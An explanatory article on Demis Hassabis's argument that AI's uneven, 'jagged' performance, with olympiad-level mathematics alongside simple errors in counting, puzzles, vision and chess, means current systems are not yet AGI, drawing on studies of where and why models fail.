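# Demis Hassabis on "jagged" AI: why uneven performance counts against calling it AGI

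## Where the word "jagged" came from, 2023 to mid-2025

AI models that win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six hard proof problems for school students, can also make basic mistakes in high-school mathematics. In a conversation that Versolexis' *The Future of Intelligence* reproduces, the mathematician Hannah Fry asked Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, why this happens. Researchers call such performance jagged because it is very strong on some tasks and poor on others that people find easy. Hassabis argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine whose intelligence is as general as a person's, would be consistent, so a jagged system does not yet count as AGI.

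Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and later merged it with its Google Brain research group. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. He was chief executive of Google DeepMind until 5 August 2026, when Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Hassabis is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery business. In his note to staff that day, he described AGI as "close at hand" (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). In 2025 he was still running the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, and he did not exempt them when he spoke of the flaws in "today's systems".

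Hassabis has a demanding definition of AGI. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as wanting a system "capable of exhibiting all the cognitive capabilities humans can". In July 2025, he explained why he uses people as the standard in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He said the human brain is roughly a general Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He also took the fact that human minds built modern civilisation as evidence of how general the brain is. The argument depends mostly on the second reason, because an ordinary laptop is also roughly a general Turing machine and nobody calls it a general intelligence.

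He also described how he would test a system. He would run what he called a "brute force" test on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that people can do, then give a few hundred of the world's best experts a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. He would also look for a few outstanding feats, such as proposing a new hypothesis in physics of the kind Einstein produced or inventing a game as deep as Go. Fridman objected that people have obvious flaws too, and that experts might soon take the system's achievements for granted and focus on one weakness. Hassabis agreed that the feats matter, but he still wanted to check for flaws. He did not say how many small failures a system could have and still pass.

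The systems at issue are language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. They read and write text in tokens, which are single units often several letters long. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem at length before it answers. Hassabis called these "thinking systems" and in July 2025 described them as the new paradigm of the past year. Some of the best-known examples of jaggedness predate these models.

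### The consultants' frontier

The word "jagged" entered the discussion through a study of office work. Researchers at Harvard Business School and elsewhere ran an experiment with the Boston Consulting Group and released a working paper in September 2023, which was formally published in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, covered 758 consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level, some of whom were given GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023.

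Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well. About half the consultants (385) worked through up to 18 tasks on inventing and launching a new shoe, from brainstorming ideas to drafting a press release. The other 373 worked on a single business case, in which they had to decide which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in a set of interview notes. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 could handle the shoe tasks from simple prompts but would go wrong on the business case without careful human guidance.

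| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Business case: share with the correct answer | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Business case: coherence of the written argument, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, the consultants with AI also completed 12.2% more of the work and did it 25.1% faster. On the business case, they were wrong more often, but graders preferred the AI-assisted arguments even among the wrong answers. The group given guidance on using the tool did worst, though the gap between the two AI groups is only weakly significant.

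A jagged frontier was a boundary that ran unevenly between tasks that seemed similarly difficult, and the consultants could not tell where it was. Ethan Mollick, one of the paper's co-authors, wrote in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs* that no one knows the full range of what the most advanced models can do. The experiment is good evidence that skilled people misjudge the boundary in their own field, but much weaker evidence about how uneven the model was, since only one task lay outside the frontier and the researchers had designed it to. The experiment also measured people working with GPT-4, not GPT-4 alone, and had no bearing on whether GPT-4 was a general intelligence.

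### Karpathy's post

On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used "jagged" to describe AI's intelligence rather than its boundary. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a post on X, he called the phrase "the word I came up with" for models that solve complex mathematics problems but stumble on "very dumb" ones. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the consultant study, and that twenty minutes later Karpathy wrote that he was doubting himself and might have come across it. O'Toole concludes that the study probably inspired the phrase. That seems right, though Karpathy's half-admission is nearly the only evidence.

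His examples were small and easy to check. A leading model said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9 (9.9 is bigger, because it equals 9.90). Models made nonsensical moves at noughts and crosses. ChatGPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier", which has three. Models that could recognise thousands of kinds of dogs or flowers could not tell whether two circles overlapped.

These were failures of models from mid-2024 or earlier, before the first reasoning models reached the public, so they are little evidence about any particular later model. A later model may count the letters in "barrier" correctly and have weak spots elsewhere, so the examples matter less than the contrast Karpathy drew from them. He wrote that people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. He gave no source, and the description is rough, since a brilliant mathematician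 can be a terrible speller. But it explains why the failures are surprising. Someone who sees a student write a correct olympiad proof can safely assume that the student can count to three, but in 2024 it was unsafe to assume that a model could do the simplest tasks because it did well on the hardest ones.

Karpathy did not think these were "fundamental issues". He wanted more work on every stage of building a model, not just on making it bigger, and above all on what he called "cognitive self-knowledge", roughly a model's grasp of what it does and does not know. He thought developers had relied too much on training models to imitate human answers. He advised users to give the models work they are good at and keep a human in the loop. The post did not discuss AGI.

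### Pichai's "AJI"

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, connected jaggedness to AGI in a June 2025 interview with Lex Fridman. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman loosely defined AGI as human expert level "at a lot of the main fields of pursuit" and asked whether it might arrive by 2030. Pichai replied that there was another term to consider, AJI, for artificial jagged intelligence.

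Pichai did not claim to have coined the term, though some press reports credit him with it. "I don't know who used it first, maybe Karpathy did," he told Fridman. Karpathy's post uses "jagged intelligence" without "artificial" or the abbreviation, so Pichai's guess is right about the idea but may be wrong about the abbreviation, whose origin is unclear.

Pichai's examples were close to Karpathy's from eleven months earlier: numerical errors, and counting the r's in "strawberry", which he said most models seemed to get wrong. He used them to describe the stage AI had reached, saying "I feel like we are in the AJI phase", with dramatic progress overall but some things that did not work well. He saw glimpses of AGI when riding in a driverless Waymo through crowded San Francisco streets, but at other moments he saw how far off it was. He expected AGI slightly after 2030 but said the definition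 hardly mattered, because progress by then would be dramatic whatever it was called.

Pichai called jaggedness a phase, which implies that it will pass, but he gave no argument that it would. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an economics paper that takes the term from Karpathy and much of its motivation from the consultant study, gives a reason to doubt it. Gans lays tasks out along a line. The model has the right answer at scattered points and interpolates between them, so its expected error is zero at a known point and greatest in the middle of a gap. He compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average length of the span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users of a model likewise spend more of their time in its weak regions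 than a plain average over gaps suggests.

Doubling the number of supports would cut the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The walk would be safer, but the person crossing would still spend 80% of it on the longer spans. The same is true in the general version of the model. If the known points fall at random with density λ, the average gap is 1/λ, but the average gap around a randomly chosen task is 2/λ, which is twice as large for any λ. Scaling up therefore reduces the errors but doesn't change the relative unevenness. This result depends heavily on the assumption that new knowledge lands at random. A developer who found and filled the widest gaps first would end up with a more even bridge, and the mathematics doesn't rule that out.

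### Hassabis's condition

A jagged system could also count as AGI. Mollick came close to saying so in April 2025 about two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he was unsure whether they were AGI, given the problems with defining the term, but thought people could credibly see them as "Jagged AGI". He described them as superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but unreliable enough that finding out where they worked often took human expertise.

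Hassabis had already ruled out that combination in the January 2025 interview with Kantrowitz. He said that current models were "not consistent across the board", because they were very strong in some things and "surprisingly weak and flawed in other areas", and that an AGI should show "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board for all cognitive tasks". He did not use the word "jagged" in that answer. In July, a month after Pichai used the word on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hassabis used it there to state the same requirement, saying that a true AGI would not be "a jagged intelligence".

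Part of the condition follows from his definition. If AGI means having all the cognitive capabilities that people have, a system that lacks one ordinary human ability doesn't qualify, however many medals it wins. Reliability is a further requirement. A model that counts letters correctly nine times in ten has the ability in some sense, and people miscount too. To exclude that model, Hassabis needs "capability" to mean something a system can do dependably. That reading is reasonable, but he has to add it to the definition. His own wording, "pretty consistent", allows some mistakes.

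In January 2025, Hassabis said AI systems lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones) and long-term memory, as well as consistency. He spent the longest on invention. A system could play Go at world-champion level, but he asked whether it could have invented Go, or arrived at relativity with the information Einstein had. A model that performed equally well on every other task would still have failed that test. He put AGI "probably three to five years away", which means between early 2028 and early 2030.

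## The Olympiad gold medal and the argument from inconsistency, July to December 2025

In July 2025, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Deep Think is a mode in which the model explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports a score of 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, which about 8% of contestants win. Hassabis later contrasted this result with AI's simple mistakes.

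The IMO's coordinators graded the proofs by the criteria they use for students. The model worked from the official problem statements, wrote its proofs in natural language and finished within the contest's limit of four and a half hours. A year earlier, two other DeepMind systems together scored 28 points, a silver-medal standard, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. Willison (2025) notes that an OpenAI model also scored 35 points and that both models failed only on problem 6.

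To prepare its model for the contest, Google trained it further on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. Students also study old solutions and learn tricks from coaches, so this preparation makes the proofs only slightly less impressive. The organisers confirmed that the answers were complete and correct, but did not check the model or how it produced them.

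The public got a different version of the system. Luong and Lockhart promised "a version" of it, first to trusted testers and then to subscribers to Google AI Ultra, a paid plan. In *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, Breuer (2025) calls what subscribers had by September "a lightweight version". According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, the public version was better than before at precise computation but showed limited creativity and sometimes struggled with citations.

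This matters because Hassabis compares the gold medal with mistakes people see in everyday chatbots, so he is partly comparing different systems. A clean test would give elementary questions to the system that won gold, with as much time as it had at the Olympiad. He described no such test when he discussed consistency in September and December. Still, the systems are closely related, and a chatbot that is good at hard mathematics looks odd when it slips on easy mathematics, even if it is below gold-medal level.

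### What Hassabis said from August to December

On 11 August Google released an episode of the podcast Google AI: Release Notes, *Demis Hassabis on shipping momentum, better evals and world models* (2025), which includes nearly three minutes on jagged intelligence. In the main passage, transcribed in Gallardo's *Demis Hassabis en el podcast Release Notes*, Hassabis said that the models could "still make simple mistakes in high school maths or simple logic problems", or in simple games, "if they're posed in a certain way". He took this to mean that "there's still something kind of missing", and named consistency as one of the things full AGI would need. The Hans India's *Google DeepMind CEO* attributes these mistakes to the model that won gold, but in Gallardo's clip Hassabis says only "they".

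He was blunter in September, at a conference run by the All-In podcast. He said some competitors call today's models "PhD intelligences", and added, "I think that's a nonsense" (transcript in The Singju Post, *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science*, 2025). He said the models had some PhD-level capabilities, but a general intelligence would perform at that level across the board. Chatbots, he said, could still get high-school mathematics and simple counting wrong. He named no company, but Futurism connects the remark to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had launched GPT-5 the month before with the claim that using it was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything".

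He said that day that AI systems lacked not only consistency but also the ability to form new theories and to go on learning after release. He put AGI five to ten years away, longer than the three to five years he had given in January.

In December, Hannah Fry asked Hassabis about models winning medals while making basic mistakes. He called the mismatch one of the key reasons "why we're not at AGI yet", as quoted in StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis* (2025). He said the models were "maybe even like PhD level" at some things and below high-school level at others, and he was surprised that they could not yet play decent chess. This fits his September remarks, in which he objected to calling the models PhD level in general but did not deny that they reached that level in some areas.

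### The argument, step by step

Hassabis has never set the argument out formally. Put together, his statements come to something like this:

1. An AGI would be consistent. It would not make simple mistakes, whatever the task and however someone words the question.
2. Today's systems can do some very hard things, such as solving IMO problems.
3. Today's systems also make simple mistakes in school mathematics, counting, logic and games, at least when someone words the question in a certain way.
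4. So today's systems are inconsistent (from 2 and 3).
5. So today's systems are not AGI (from 1 and 4).

The argument doesn't need the gold medal, because premises 1 and 3 already rule the systems out as AGI. Including the medal answers people who treat it as evidence of general ability, as it would be in a student. If premises 2 and 3 are both true of the same model, its medal is much weaker evidence about the rest of its abilities than a student's would be.

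Better models could make Premise 3 false, since it describes particular models at a particular time. Premise 1 is about what "AGI" should mean. Mollick, who was willing to speak of "Jagged AGI", could accept everything Hassabis says about the mistakes and still reject the conclusion by rejecting Premise 1.

### Across tasks and across wordings

"Inconsistent" covers two faults here. A model may be good at one task and bad at another, as with proofs and chess. It may also answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another, which is what Hassabis means by questions "posed in a certain way". He usually mentions both faults together. In February 2026 he made the second explicit, saying that systems are poor at some things "including sometimes the same things" they are good at (The Tribune, *"Today's AI cannot make long-term coherent plans," says DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*,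 2026).

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Two models attempt ten easy tasks, each worded ten ways. Model A gets nine tasks right in every wording and always fails the tenth, chess. Model B gets every task right in nine of its ten wordings. Both score 90%. Users can learn not to give model A chess, but they have no task they can safely give model B, because any question might be in a wording it fails.

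Model B's fault also raises more doubt about whether the model has the ability at all. A teacher whose pupil could solve a problem only in the textbook's phrasing would suspect that the pupil had learned the phrasing. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that asks each question in one wording can also miss the fault, because Model B would score 100% if the test happened to use the wordings it answers correctly.

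Tools could fix model A's weakness at chess fairly easily. On the August podcast, Hassabis said that a model can call other programs while it thinks, and asked whether chess should be part of the main model or left to a specialist program such as Stockfish. For people, he said, anything outside the body is a tool, but for a digital system the line is blurred. If the tool counts as part of the system, model A no longer has the weakness. Model B might still fail, because an odd wording could keep it from recognising that it needs the tool. In December Hassabis said that models did not yet reliably use their thinking time to check their answers with tools, and that they were "maybe" only halfway there.

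### How long it should take to find a flaw

Hassabis judges whether a system's mistakes are rare enough by how hard they are to find. In August, according to The Hans India, he said that it should not be "that easy for the average person to just find a trivial flaw". He had been more specific in an on-stage interview at Google's developer conference in May. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that one person could find an obvious hole in existing systems within minutes, but that with an AGI it should take a team of experts "like a couple of months".

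Simple probability shows how far apart those two standards are. If each question a tester tries has a chance *p* of exposing a flaw, independently of the others, the tester will need 1/*p* questions on average to find the first flaw.

| Chance that a question exposes a flaw | Average questions to the first flaw | Time at one question a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 20 minutes |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | about 167 hours |

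The 5% row roughly matches Hassabis's description of 2025. (In January 2026 he used a similar figure about work, saying that a system good at 95% of a task is "no good" to someone who wants to hand over all of it, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026).) In the 0.01% row, one person would need about four working weeks to find the first flaw. The team of experts is a much harder test. If 100 experts each tried 50 questions a day for 40 working days, they would get through 200,000. For the first flaw to take that long on average, *p* would have to be 0.0005%, one ten-thousandth of 5%.

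Real testers do not choose questions at random, so *p* depends on the tester as well as the model. The Hans India reports that Gemini models scored 99.2% on the AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students. If everyday questions were like AIME questions, a tester would need to ask about 125 to find a mistake. Hassabis thought a few minutes were enough, probably because people look for weak spots and try strange wordings, while benchmark questions are standard in content and form. He made a related complaint in August, when he called for harder and broader benchmarks that would cover things like intuitive physics.

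The test also concerns what one person can find, rather than what many people find together. If a million people each tried 20 questions on a system with a 0.01% failure rate, they would find about 2,000 mistakes. Social media would be full of screenshots, even though a typical person would have found no mistakes. A collection of embarrassing answers is therefore weak evidence that a system fails Hassabis's test, unless it includes the number of questions people tried.

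What should count as a flaw is less clear. One wrong sum in 10,000 is a slip, and people make slips too. In May, Hassabis used the word "hole", which suggests something larger, such as a type of question the system repeatedly gets wrong. The expert version would be more reasonable if it counted only holes, since almost any system would make at least one slip in 200,000 questions.

### People are uneven too

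One objection is that people are also jagged. A great mathematician may be hopeless at chess, and nobody concludes that the mathematician lacks general intelligence. Hassabis replied briefly in New Delhi in February 2026 that experts in mathematics would not get an easy mathematics problem wrong, according to newscontroller's *DeepMind's CEO said there are still 3 areas where AGI systems can't* (2026), a repost of a Business Insider article. The article paraphrases this part of his answer, so his exact words may have been more careful.

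The reply works well for the contrast he uses most often, between olympiad problems and elementary mathematics, because both are in the same field. But it is a little too strong, because mathematicians also drop minus signs and wording can mislead people too. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many educated people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. An expert who makes this mistake will usually find it when checking the answer, though, and in December Hassabis said models needed to get better at this kind of checking. He compared them to a person on a bad day who says the first thing that comes to mind. He told Fry that a model calculates a probability for its next token, but that probability doesn't measure how confident it should be in a whole statement, and it sometimes answers when it should decline.

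The reply does not work for chess, since a mathematician can play chess badly without failing at any mathematics. For failures outside a system's strong fields, Hassabis has to rely on a distinction he made in May between "typical human intelligence", roughly what 90% of people can do, and AGI, which he measures by what the human brain's architecture makes possible. His examples were Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie. The unevenness of individual people doesn't matter by that standard, because he is not comparing AI with any individual.

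But Einstein, Mozart and Curie were three people, so they show that a human brain can reach each of those heights, not that one brain can reach them all, let alone without weak spots. The human example gives Hassabis good grounds to expect reliability on easy problems within a field and on things nearly every adult can do, such as counting. It gives him much less reason to expect one system to be consistent across every expert skill. He can still require that consistency, but that part of premise 1 is his own choice of standard.

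### Scaling and what is missing

Some press reports presented the argument as a judgment on scaling, which means improving models by training them with more data and computing power. According to The Hans India, Hassabis argued in August that scaling alone would not be enough to reach AGI. In the transcripts, he is less certain of this and more positive about scaling. In September he said "maybe scaling will get us there", though he would bet that one or two breakthroughs were still missing. In December he told Fry that Google DeepMind put half its effort into scaling and half into innovation, and that he expected to need both. Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025) reports that he expressed the same view in May. He also told Fry that his company had not hit a wall, and that although returns from scaling might be diminishing, the gains in Gemini 3, its newest model, were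 well worth the investment.

The five steps above don't help answer this question, because they describe what the systems get wrong and would apply equally whether the cure turned out to be larger models, new methods or a set of small repairs. Hassabis went further in August, when he inferred from the mistakes that "something" was missing. By December he was describing several causes. Miscounted letters, for example, might come from the way a model splits words into tokens. He calls these explanations "theories" in StationLM's transcript, while Versolexis has the firmer "theoretical reasons". He said each problem "can be fixed", "and then you can see what's left". If little is left, the mistakes came from separate defects and the August inference to a deeper gap was wrong, but that inference looks much stronger if new mistakes keep appearing as developers repair the old ones.

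## What the failures are and what causes them

Hassabis usually supports his claim about simple mistakes by pointing to what people have seen in chatbots. Researchers at Princeton and his own company have produced more careful evidence. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested models including OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems they considered easy for people.

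Some of the problems were easy but tedious, such as counting words in a paragraph, evaluating a logical formula, or planning a trip within a budget. A program generated them at random and could make them longer without making any single step harder. Accuracy fell as the problems got longer. When o1 had to choose which of four sets of values made a formula true, it was right every time on formulas nested up to four levels deep. At up to twelve levels, it was right 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

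These results support Hassabis less than they seem to, because he is talking about mistakes on short questions. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, and a person doing the same work by hand would also make mistakes.

The study's altered puzzles come closer to that. Malek and colleagues changed a few words in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because two colours would both have to reach zero, making the difference between their numbers 0. Each meeting changes the difference between any two colours' numbers by 0 or 3, and the differences start at 2, 2 and 4, so none of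 them can ever reach 0.

The altered version has 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, so they all turn maroon if each purple one meets a yellow one. o1 answered "yes", but it reworked the original's argument about remainders and never gave the simple pairing.

| | Famous puzzles correct | Altered, easier puzzles correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
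| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

On about a fifth of the altered puzzles, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the original solution, which was wrong. To check that the models could do the reasoning, the researchers moved 64 of the easy puzzles to new settings, with football fans in place of chameleons. All nine models did better. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. The gain for o3 is only about three puzzles, but the agreement across models is good evidence that wording alone can cause failures, as Hassabis says. The smaller gap for o3 suggests that the problem was already shrinking.

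### Counting things in pictures

Models have had more lasting trouble with pictures. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a test of 17 tasks with five pictures each. The tasks include counting the loops in a tangle of rope, tracing a path through a maze, and spotting which shapes differ between two panels. GPT-5.5 did best of six models, getting 9 of the 85 pictures right (10.6%) and none right on 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5 got three right. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per picture.

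A person counting loops looks along each rope and keeps track of which ones are done. A model typically converts the picture once into a fixed series of visual tokens. It can shift its attention among those tokens while it reasons, but it can't go back to the picture for details the tokens left out. Zhang and colleagues also chose scenes that are hard to summarise in words. Twenty scattered dots, for example, have 190 pairwise relations. The models' errors fit this explanation. The models missed a larger share of the objects as the number grew, and when following a path they went wrong within the first step or two.

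Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost per picture. Writing image-processing code helped much more, and an agent based on Fable 5 reached 50.6%. But shadows and textures caused errors in the code's output, and the agents often missed these errors even when the marked-up picture made them obvious. Tools therefore can't fully make up for a model's weak vision if the model needs good vision to check their output.

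The scoring gave no credit for near misses, such as a count of 11 when the answer was 12. ActiveVision's scores are for models from mid-2026 or earlier and may already be out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this newer model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test tasks like following a rope through a photograph.

### Whether models can play chess

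In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science platform, launched Game Arena, where AI models play games against each other. Hassabis favours this kind of test, which gets harder as the players improve. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quotes a launch post saying that models played "not very well atm!" According to Chessdom, the models had no tools and no help with the rules, and o3 won the first exhibition tournament. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess rankings, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation.

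These rankings only compare models with each other, so they don't show whether any model plays decent chess. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an anonymous leaderboard, includes chess programs of known strength in an attempt to measure this.

| Player | Release | Rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 345 | 48 |
| Program that moves at random | | 400 | 2,003 |
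| Gemini 3 Pro, medium effort | November 2025 | 623 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high effort | November 2025 | 1963 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | September 2026 | 1996 | 61 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | November 2026 | 2243 | 13 |

Hassabis said in December 2025 that models couldn't play decent chess. That was true of Gemini 3 Pro at medium effort but probably false at high effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds to roughly 2130 on the international chess federation (FIDE) scale, the level of a strong club player. The rating is based on only 13 games, so it could be off by 200 points either way.

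Other tests give much lower results. *ChessArena* (2026) reports that none of 13 models beat a program that plays like a human amateur. *ChessBench* (2026), a note signed by Claude.ai about a different leaderboard, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a rating of 1149, while chessbenchllm rates it 2178 at high effort. Test conditions could explain much of the difference, since Gemini 3 Pro's rating changes by 1,340 points when only the effort level changes. The best models probably play decent chess now if they have enough time to think.

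The models are still less reliable than people at following the rules. Club players very rarely attempt an illegal move. Gemini 4 Carbon's first attempt at a move is legal 99.8% of the time at medium effort, so if its errors are independent, it will attempt an illegal move in about 8% of games in which it makes 40 moves. On the same assumption, Claude Fable 5.2, at 98.2%, will attempt one in about half of such games.

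### Tokens that hide letters

Of the simple mistakes models make, miscounting letters has the best-understood cause. Suppose a model's software splits "strawberry" into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives three code numbers, say 310, 72 and 4805, which don't show which letters the tokens contain. To count the r's, it must have learned from other text that the first token contains one r, the second none and the third two, and it must then add them up. People rarely write down the spelling of word fragments, so the model has little to learn from. A reasoning model can get around this by writing the word out one letter at a time, which gives each letter its own token.

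In tests by Malek and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly counted how often a word appeared in a short paragraph every time, but did the same for a letter in only 30% of cases, even with five attempts at each. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a letter usually occurs more often than a word. o1 scored 100% on both, which shows that the weakness can be fixed. Hassabis suggested on Google DeepMind's December podcast that the way a model turns an image into tokens could also cause mistakes, and ActiveVision's results are consistent with that.

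### Uneven training

Developers train reasoning models partly with verifiable rewards, which are based on answers that a program can check. The model writes many solutions to a problem, the program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in the correct solutions more likely. This works well for mathematics and code but is much harder to apply to giving sensible advice, because no program can reliably mark the answer. Karpathy attributes jaggedness partly to this training, since skills close to the rewarded tasks improve quickly while others lag. Morris, Altman and their colleagues at Google DeepMind also think such training may make models more jagged, though they offer this as something to investigate (*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, 2026).

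This can't be the whole explanation, because a program can easily check letter counts and chess moves. When models fail at those tasks, the more likely reason is that developers didn't train them much on them. Some weaknesses therefore reflect developers' priorities rather than limits on what the method can teach.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, attribute these failures to gaps in the training data. Most text records what people concluded, and much less shows how they noticed a mistake or decided to change their approach. The researchers asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to build a web application for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but often included impossible positions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had already loaded a chess library that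 could have caught the error, but did not use it to check the positions. Hassabis describes the same weakness when he says that models don't reliably use their thinking time to check their work.

Mineault and colleagues also look for signs of self-correction in long tasks. If a model were equally likely to make a fatal error in every minute of work, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would be about 0.3 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. The ratio is about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people, whose success therefore falls more slowly as tasks get very long. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the task length at which models succeed half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio stayed about the same. They conclude that models now make fewer errors per step but have not become better at recovering from them.

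That conclusion is plausible, but the human figure could have another explanation. A group that mixes experts with people who can't do the task at all will show the same slow decline, even if nobody recovers from mistakes.

### Learning only what the task needs

A network can also do well on average after learning only part of a skill. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small networks on an artificial game in which every correct answer is known. Each round shows four weights in five slots, and the network has to predict which of three categories the next round will fall into. A perfect prediction depends only on the total weight in slot 1 and on a hidden switch that earlier rounds turned on or off.

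After training, Tsiokos used a simple classifier to test which totals could be read from the network's internal state. It recovered slot 1's total 97–98% of the time, but the other slots' totals only 5–10% of the time. The network had learned addition where it was useful for prediction and little of it elsewhere. By analogy, a language model might learn the parts of arithmetic that help on its training problems and be poor at the rest.

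The networks also made serious errors on the game itself. Their average error was tiny, but Tsiokos then tested them on specially constructed sequences, some with as many as eight uninformative rounds after the one that set the switch. In the worst cases the predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences from the correct ones. A network that had the switch the wrong way round would also be off by 0.25, because the correct probabilities for the three categories are ½, ¼ and ¼ with the switch off, and ¼, ¼ and ½ with it on.

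Giving the networks the exact totals reduced the errors but did not remove them all, so partial learning of addition explains only some of the failures. Tsiokos has not tested whether the result holds for larger systems.

### Repairing one cause at a time

Hassabis expected developers to fix the known causes and then see what was left, and some of the fixes have worked. o1 could count letters in ordinary paragraphs, and models' chess ratings have risen sharply since 2025. In mid-2026, models still had a large weakness with pictures.

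How developers fix a failure matters as much as whether they fix it, because the fix can help show whether different failures share a cause. If a model counts letters well after training on thousands of letter-counting questions, this shows only that letter counting can be taught. But if training a model to check its own answers in mathematics also reduced its mistakes in chess and on altered puzzles, that would be good evidence that the failures had a common cause, and that the cause was now weaker.

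### What an average hides

Benchmarks can hide the pattern of a model's failures because they usually report averages. Suppose a system gets one answer in ten wrong at random. Asking it the same question three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy from 90% to 97.2%, and asking five times raises it to 99.1%. Repetition doesn't help Model A in the earlier example, which also scored 90% but always failed at chess, so its accuracy stays at 90% overall and at zero for someone who only wants help with chess.

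Gans's bridge, with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, shows how this can harm a user. In his model, the average error on a span is its length divided by 6. Suppose using the AI on a task is worth 1 minus the error, and not using it is worth 0. On a benchmark that gives each span equal weight, the average length is 5 metres, so using the AI seems to be worth 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17 per task. But the average length that users meet is 6.8 metres, so the true value is 1 − 6.8/6, or about −0.13, which is worse than not using the AI.

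A user who knows where the long spans are can avoid them. The short spans cover 20% of the tasks, and on those the AI is worth 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. Averaged over all tasks, that is a gain of about 0.13, whereas the same model produces a loss for a user who doesn't know its weak areas.

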